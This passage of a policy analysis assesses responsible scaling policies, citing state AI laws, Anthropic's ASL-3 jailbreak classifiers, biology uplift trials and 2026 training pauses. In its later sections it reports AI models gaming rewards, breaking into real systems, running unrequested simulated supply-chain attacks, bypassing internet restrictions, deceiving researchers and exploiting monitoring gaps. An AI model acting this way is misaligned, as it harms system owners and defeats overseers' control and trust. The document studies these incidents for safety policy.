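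These statements are imperfect evidence, because a sponsor who wants votes has good reason to describe a bill as what responsible companies already do, whether or not he got the idea from them. The commitments Wiener's office mentions also include promises companies made to governments, not all of which were RSPs. But the advocates' theory was that existing practice would make regulation easier to pass. If lawmakers found it useful to point to company policies, that supports the theory even if they got the idea elsewhere.

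The arguments over SB 53 support the same conclusion. In its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reproduces, Anthropic cited its RSP and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Without the law, it added, companies might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In the extracts the committee printed, they objected to the exemption for smaller companies, the quarterly reports, the whistleblower rules and the penalties, but not to the basic requirement to write and publish a safety framework. They would probably not have accepted that requirement so easily at the end of 2023, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a document.

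The bill's history also suggests that company practice shaped the details, and not always for the better. An earlier version required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing their testing procedures "in specific detail". In September 2025, the legislature renamed this document a "frontier AI framework", close to the term that companies used, and asked developers only to describe how they approached each subject. The same amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty. Lawmakers made these changes to reduce opposition, so RSPs alone don't explain them, but the final requirement is noticeably closer than the earlier one to what companies were already publishing.

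SB 53 had other causes besides RSPs. Its focus on transparency came largely from Newsom's experts, whose report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom had appointed them because he thought SB 1047 was the wrong approach, and any bill that ignored their report would have risked a second veto. RSPs explain why SB 53 requires a framework with thresholds and safeguards, but they do much less to explain its reporting rules and protection for employees.

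The influence on New York and Illinois was mostly indirect. Illinois modelled its law largely on those of California and New York, and New York brought the RAISE Act into line with California's SB 53 after both bills had passed their legislatures. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework. The main exception to this influence is Illinois's yearly audit, which no leading company's policy required in the form that Illinois chose.

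SB 294 shows that a Californian legislator would have proposed rules based on responsible scaling even if Anthropic had never published its policy. Such rules would have been less likely to pass in 2025 if lawmakers could not have said that the largest companies were already following them. The advocates can therefore claim more credit in California than in Europe, where a general duty to manage risk was on its way before RSPs existed.

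Advocates of responsible scaling policies can claim credit for a weaker result, though. Three states have made company policies compulsory and enforceable, and one of them, Illinois, will start checking in 2028 whether companies follow theirs. None of the three sets a limit on acceptable danger or can make a developer stop. The Illinois checks are a limited form of Amodei's "testing and auditing regimes", and the only one in the country. Hubinger's version, in which governments block a company until it meets a safety standard, exists nowhere in the United States.

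## What happened when models neared the thresholds

American and European rules let developers set their own thresholds, so company policies have mostly determined when a model needed stronger safeguards. Prediction 4 was that these thresholds would force developers to build the safeguards, and that a model crossing a threshold would give outsiders clear evidence of danger. The best-documented test of both claims is Anthropic's move to ASL-3 in May 2025.

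### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a model as crossing the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Such a model needed two sets of safeguards. For deployment, Anthropic's testers had to show that realistic attackers, even persistent ones, were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also had to be able to find and fix new jailbreaks promptly. For security, it had to protect the model's weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It did not have to stop governments that targeted it specifically, or the sophisticated insiders it had excluded that month.

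The policy also put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Anthropic explained when it announced the change that it had to apply the higher standard to any model that reached the threshold and any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below it.

### What Anthropic built

Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that making such a weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so an attacker would need a model's help over many exchanges. Anthropic therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which bypass a model's protections reliably and repeatedly. It did not try to stop people from looking up single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

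Anthropic's main defence was "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic described which uses were prohibited, clearly acceptable or in between, and then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

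Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to find universal jailbreaks. They and other testers found a few that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. Organisations with a legitimate need for the blocked material could apply for an exemption.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Most were standard good practice, such as requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The unusual one limited how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. A large model's weights are very large files, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is more likely to be caught. Anthropic called this control preliminary and expected to tighten it.

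The threshold led Anthropic to build classifiers, but their coverage had a large gap. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The ASL-3 standard let Anthropic reduce safeguards for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, which is hard to believe of a group that large.

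### A precaution that the policy required

Anthropic started work on the safeguards before it had a model that clearly needed them. It had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold, but expected that a later model might not be. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tried.

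Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It called its decision "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*) and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model didn't need them. In September 2025, Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

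The word "precautionary" understates the policy's role, because failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger the requirement. A rule that required proof of danger would not have been triggered. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### Karnofsky's verdict

Karnofsky worked mainly on the RSP from January 2025, so he saw its effects inside Anthropic more closely than outsiders could. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very similar to the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

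Karnofsky thought the policy helped coordination as much as research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to Claude had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. A public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. He was less sure that resistance to jailbreaks on this one subject deserved so much effort.

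Karnofsky thought the policy's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he thought was good, but it also drew attention to protecting model weights, perhaps at the expense of more routine improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought they had to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its new limits on outgoing data.

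Karnofsky thought the policy gave Anthropic the wrong incentives at the higher levels. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then need to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could put resources into long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline didn't come soon.

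Karnofsky was defending a decision to drop those higher requirements, so he had reason to stress their drawbacks but little reason to exaggerate the old policy's success against jailbreaks. That makes his account of the success more credible. His conclusion that a goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable also fits what happened. But it is a problem for the 2023 plan, because safeguards are hardest to build for the most dangerous models.

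### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI's framework bars it from releasing a model at the "High" level without sufficient safeguards. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI applied that level in biology for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity with a coding model, as its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains. Both designations were precautions, because OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold.

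Two companies with differently worded thresholds had therefore both responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards first and leaving open whether their models were dangerous. Anthropic says some other companies have also built bioweapons classifiers like its own. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, its own framework or both, and there is no account from OpenAI like Karnofsky's that would help settle which.

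The first half of prediction 4 was mostly correct for safeguards that a company could build on its own at a reasonable cost. Anthropic employees have provided good evidence that the company's policy caused it to build these safeguards, although they are not independent sources. The prediction failed at the higher levels, where Anthropic changed the requirements before any model triggered them.

### Why tests could rule danger out but not in

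Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it wrote that this had mostly not happened. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but Anthropic often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. It described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". This uncertainty left it with a weak case to present to others.

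A low score on the quick tests is decent evidence that a model is safe, because a model that knows less virology than a virologist probably can't replace one. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and manual skill, and has to recognise when the model's advice is wrong.

For several years this asymmetry didn't matter, because models did badly on the tests. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a co-author of a laboratory trial on novices. Once models pass such tests, a company can no longer use the results to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that it is high either.

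The next step is to test people, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such test of Claude. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The test measures how good a plan people can write, but provides little evidence of whether they could carry it out. Even so, the institute found no comparable trial by any of the six other companies it examined.

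### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether people can do the laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

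Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one. The researchers supplied the equipment but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research group that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

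| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes with a pipette | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

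The interval is so wide because almost every participant failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

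This trial makes a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025 unlikely, which surprised many of the experts who had made forecasts, but it does not show that AI is safe. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, so more practised users might have got more help. The trial also did not cover people with real expertise. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could make a weapon.

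The trial was also slow. According to the post for METR, it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The post proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quick tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Anthropic had built its ASL-3 safeguards this way, and if it had waited for Hong and colleagues' results, it would still have had no clear reason to act.

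Anthropic also mentioned supporting "an extensive wet-lab trial" whose results remained ambiguous. This was probably the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. They thank four Anthropic employees for help with its design and operation, and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. Their participants also used Claude without its classifiers, which presumably required Anthropic's cooperation. The main evidence against this is that Karnofsky described the results of Anthropic's trial as "forthcoming" on 24 February 2026, six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper. He may have written that earlier or meant another study. Neither Anthropic nor Hong and colleagues say outright that the two trials are the same.

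Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. This is a modest version of the consensus that thresholds were meant to produce, and it came from a trial that found no clear effect.

### The 2023 argument about capability tests

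The ambiguity in biology bears on the 2023 dispute between Hubinger and Krueger over whether developers can test capabilities reliably. Hubinger, posting as evhub, argued that new techniques for getting more out of a model had added little compared with making models larger. For example, he thought chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was "just not that helpful on most tasks".

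That example has not held up well. From late 2024, companies trained models, including o3, to reason at length before answering, with large gains in mathematics and science. Hubinger's practical suggestions have held up better. He proposed restricting access to the most capable models and testing directly for abilities that would make a model much more useful inside a larger system, such as correcting its own errors.

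But Anthropic's biology threshold is based on how much a model helps a person with little training, which depends on the person as well as the model. A developer could measure the model's knowledge perfectly and still not know whether it had reached the threshold. This was a bigger problem in biology than any failure to find out what the models could do. Krueger came closer to seeing it, because the larger systems he warned about included people as well as technology. He also thought it would take years of research just to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

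The same ambiguity affects the higher thresholds. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can reasonably ask how much more help a model would have to give to cross it.

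The problem extends beyond biology, and by May 2026 ruling out danger had become difficult too. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May, found significant problems with the analysis, and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim.

### Whether cybersecurity was clearer

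Evidence about cyberattacks should be easier to get. A model can attempt a whole attack by itself on a simulated network, so nobody has to train novices or supply a laboratory. Testers can repeat the attempt many times and see at once whether each one worked, so they don't have to wait a year for results on a new model.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. On 7 August, OpenAI used familiar precautionary wording, saying it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level in cybersecurity, about seven months after its first "High" designation in the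 field. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached as definite a conclusion about biology.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. This arrangement is close to Hubinger's suggestion about restricting access.

On 28 September, the British institute reported the results of testing an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by compromising software that the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the systems it attacked were outside the limits of its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks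 were simulated, so the result does not show how often the released version would do this in the real world. But the result comes from a government body, concerns a current model, and measures completed attacks, whereas the biology tests measure knowledge.

The advocates can't credit thresholds with all of this clarity. In July, before OpenAI raised the possibility of a "Critical" designation, its agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cyber evaluation. That would have alarmed people whether or not OpenAI had a framework. Both the break-in and the possible designation were recent when, on 4 September, state legislators asked the leading companies for a pacing agreement, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the request. The break-in, rather than the framework, may also explain OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra.

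Hubinger argued in 2023 that it hardly mattered which dangerous capabilities developers measured, because most of them should rise together. The capabilities may have done so, but the evidence for them did not become clear at the same time. The second half of prediction 4 failed in biology, the field for which Anthropic and METR had worked out their thresholds in most detail. It partly came true in cybersecurity, three years after the first RSP and only after a real attack.

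## Whether any company paused

Prediction 5 was that developers would pause when their safeguards were not ready. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI halted some of its training twice and Anthropic did so once. How much these pauses support the 2023 case depends on what the advocates and companies had promised, and on why the companies stopped.

### What the advocates and companies promised

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which defends Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, describes a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal" of the RSP project. Karnofsky thought a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat because of their policies, but this was never a major part of his hopes. His goals were to make developers work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He argues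 that none of these required a company to pause without regulation.

Karnofsky's writing from the time mostly supports him. *We're Not Ready* presented agreement on conditional pauses as a route to regulation. His report on if-then commitments included a promise to delay development, if necessary, until safeguards were in place, but it also suggested an escape clause. When readers quoted such passages to him in 2026, he replied that he had always expected change to come through government policy.

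METR, Christiano and especially Hubinger, whose plan began with companies committing to stop, relied more on companies pausing by themselves.

A company can also promise to pause while hoping it never has to. Anthropic's original policy made such a promise, and Karnofsky accepts that the policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown if a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

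Critics say the impression came from more than the text. Habryka recalls many Anthropic employees telling him that the policy bound the company. He says that at most they added that Anthropic would revise it as it learned more, and that they did not tell him the commitment depended on other companies making the same one. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what.

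Karnofsky is right about his own aims, but they don't settle what Anthropic owed to people who had read its policy or talked to its staff. A fair test of prediction 5 is whether developers stopped when their published conditions required it. In the same post, he wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. He expected that a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that some competitors just behind it would see an opportunity.

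### Before the summer of 2026

No leading developer seems to have announced a halt to training before mid-2026 that its framework required, though one may have halted without disclosing it. When OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Almost four weeks later, Fortune's Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a temporary pause in advanced training.

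One reason for this is that companies could meet the requirements that came into force. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards in place when it released Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require it to stop. The requirements for later thresholds were likely to force a halt, but Anthropic dropped them before any model triggered them. Habryka had repeatedly told people that Anthropic could not make its models secure against state-backed hackers, and that it would change the standard before it had to meet it.

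Anthropic did interrupt its own work several times in early 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company describes three interruptions:

- In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to game its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a reviewer that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the training tasks.
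- In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks and simulated systems in which a model practises) for about a month. It had been producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those in use and withdrew them until it had fixed them.
- Also in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and stopped work on most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer.

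Anthropic lost time to all three, and in the first two it corrected training that had gone wrong. But it attributes them to flawed training tasks and growing security risks, not to a capability threshold, and none of them halted its model training as a whole.

A company can restrict a release without pausing development. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in April that it would not release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. The restriction kept a dangerous tool from most potential attackers and presumably cost Anthropic some revenue, but the company could still use the model and train its successors, and it had Mythos 5 by June. Anthropic's RSP can't have required the restriction on cyber grounds, since the company had removed the policy's references to cyber operations in February.

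The most abrupt stop of the period came from the government. On 12 June, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official told Bloomberg that the letter giving the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By the end of August, Anthropic was again writing about customers who used Fable 5 and partners with access to Mythos 5. This was not a pause in the sense of prediction 5, because Anthropic had not judged its safeguards insufficient. It does show that an American authority can stop a release within hours using export controls, which are separate from the state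 laws on frontier AI.

The nearest thing to a voluntary pause before August was at OpenAI. On 20 July, the company disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained to work for long periods. It did so for safety reasons, because staff saw the model fail during use in new ways that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to build better evaluations.

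### OpenAI in August

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. Early tests also suggested that Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI first responded to the break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

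OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives rewards for succeeding. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

On 7 August, in response to Astra's test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It put all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation, under monitoring for risky actions, according to a report posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls had to stop. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that a "significant number" of these workloads were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

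OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run, but Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, not counting any losses from delay. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring, which will continue after the pause, adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

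Of the halts in 2026, the slowdown on Astra arguably comes closest to what the advocates had in mind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development as well as before release. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was at that level, but it acted on the possibility, as it and Anthropic had done in biology, and later confirmed that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI also uses the framework to comply with California's SB 53, going ahead without those safeguards could have broken state law.

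The framework does much less to explain the two-week pause. OpenAI had not designated any model "Critical" at the time of the break-in, so the framework did not yet require safeguards during development. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. It had focused its internal monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run that used tools. In August it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework.

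Altman nevertheless described the pause as keeping a promise, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. OpenAI later wrote that it had acted on its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard. The commitment exists, but it is broad, and OpenAI decides when it applies.

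### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic at first seemed to behave as Karnofsky had said a competitor would. On 14 August, it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* described this as a public gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios noted that Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two.

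On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It did so because of two sets of incidents, reported on 30 July and 4 August, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The suspension therefore probably overlapped with the statement of 14 August. It does not contradict that statement, because Anthropic never stopped all training on its most capable models, but someone who read only that statement would not have known that any work had stopped.

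Anthropic told Axios that it used the pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August it had resumed most RL and both kinds of cyber evaluation. Some high-risk environments were still out of use pending human review, and others pending a better version of the monitoring software. Anthropic has not announced when the last of them returned to use.

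The RSP did not require any of this, because version 3.4 promises a delay only in two competitive situations and Anthropic did not claim to be in either. Anthropic's tests before release had also given no warning, and the company later admitted that its auditing had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### OpenAI in September

OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter than the first. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the company's statement, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (the argument that the run was safe) that the model could not reach the live internet.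 The company said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system further. It also abandoned training the model from the stopped run.

The public heard about the pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) therefore linked the pause to those incidents. OpenAI's explanation concerns the training run, but pressure over the earlier incidents may have made it easier for the company to choose a wide pause.

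The August reforms had not worked as planned. OpenAI had told its staff then to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. In September the run failed to stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it counts the pause as 11 days, which dates its start to the incident. The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI at first stopped only one run and extended the halt later. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, including through previously unknown flaws in open-source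 software. OpenAI fixed what they found and barred the models from the internet.

Outsiders could not confirm that this was enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

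### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within what it was authorised to do or at telling users what it had done.

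OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The cancellation therefore left customers waiting less than two months for an improved Astra. The cancellation counts as a halted release, but safety and commercial reasons are hard to separate because few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI did not say that the cancelled model had crossed a threshold.

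| What stopped | How long | Trigger | Did the written policy require it? | What rivals did | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | From 7 August; release began on 3 September, with some smaller runs still on hold | Evidence about a threshold, soon after an incident | Yes, according to Axios | Anthropic said a week later that it needed no pause | No outsider named; OpenAI told the White House about the delay |
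| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Mainly an incident | Only in part, through Astra | Anthropic suspended some of its own training | No outsider named |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments and cyber evaluations | Several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August | Incidents | No | OpenAI had already paused, and restarted its largest run on 28 August | METR to review the incidents, not the pause |
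| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | An incident | Arguably, since a required safeguard had failed | No matching halt reported | METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; successor released on 17 November | Behaviour in internal tests | OpenAI cited no threshold | No matching step reported | No outsider named |

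The last column is the weakest part of the record. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have confirmed that either company stopped training, which is different from reviewing an incident. Both companies had reasons to want credit for caution, since lawmakers were pressing them to slow down. They probably did stop what they said they had stopped, because employees could easily have exposed a false claim. But a competitor deciding whether to pause as well would have had to rely on the companies' own statements.

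European law may also have contributed to the pauses, because both companies had accepted the EU Code's rule on proceeding and the Commission could impose fines from 2 August. But neither company mentions the Code in its August account of its pause.

### Whether the frameworks or the incidents did it

The first evidence for the frameworks is OpenAI's treatment of Astra. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, so a company reacting only to that event would have had no particular reason to restrict it. OpenAI singled it out because the Preparedness Framework had a level for this kind of capability, tests to show whether a model was near that level, and a rule requiring safeguards during development. The September pause also worked like an if-then commitment. OpenAI had written down an assumption that safety depended on, stopped when the assumption failed, and said in advance what it would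 need to do before restarting. A company without these practices might have fixed the gap and carried on training.

But the timing makes the incidents the more likely cause of the halts. OpenAI and Anthropic had tested models against thresholds for more than two years without announcing a halt to training, and then both halted some training within weeks of their models acting against real systems. OpenAI had treated models as "High" in biology and cybersecurity without pausing anything, as its framework allowed. Models acting outside the limits set for them led to three of the five halts in the table, and similar behaviour in tests led to a fourth.

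Comparing the two companies gives stronger evidence that written commitments did not determine who paused. OpenAI still had rules against continuing development at the "Critical" level, and Anthropic had withdrawn its pause commitment in February, yet both paused. OpenAI's pause went further, since it held back its largest run, but its incident was also worse, so the difference may have nothing to do with their policies.

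Karnofsky's own argument helps explain why. He thought a unilateral pause would look like crying wolf as long as the developer could neither prove danger nor rule it out. The break-in gave outsiders evidence they could understand without reading a safety report. When OpenAI paused a few weeks later, critics of AI companies asked for more pauses, and OpenAI's main competitor soon disclosed a similar step. Karnofsky had written that a unilateral pause could become a good idea, depending on the evidence and the politics.

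His forecast that no company would slow down significantly because of its policy still holds, though less clearly than in February. OpenAI slowed Astra partly because of its framework, restricting work for several weeks. Whether that is "significant" is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI was still able to release the model on 3 September.

Most plausibly, the incidents made OpenAI willing to stop, and its framework influenced what it stopped and for how long. There is no good evidence that the RSP caused Anthropic's pause, although years of work under the policy may have helped the company find and fix the problems. So prediction 5 came true in a limited form. Companies halted training because their safeguards were insufficient, but a written threshold clearly contributed to only one pause, which came just after a serious accident.

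None of these halts tested the promise to pause under the hardest conditions. METR had imagined a developer that might have to wait indefinitely for advances in basic science while competitors moved ahead. The safeguards needed in 2026 were mostly better isolation, monitoring and training tasks, which engineers could improve in days or weeks. OpenAI had resumed training by October, and in November it claimed that its newest model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work.

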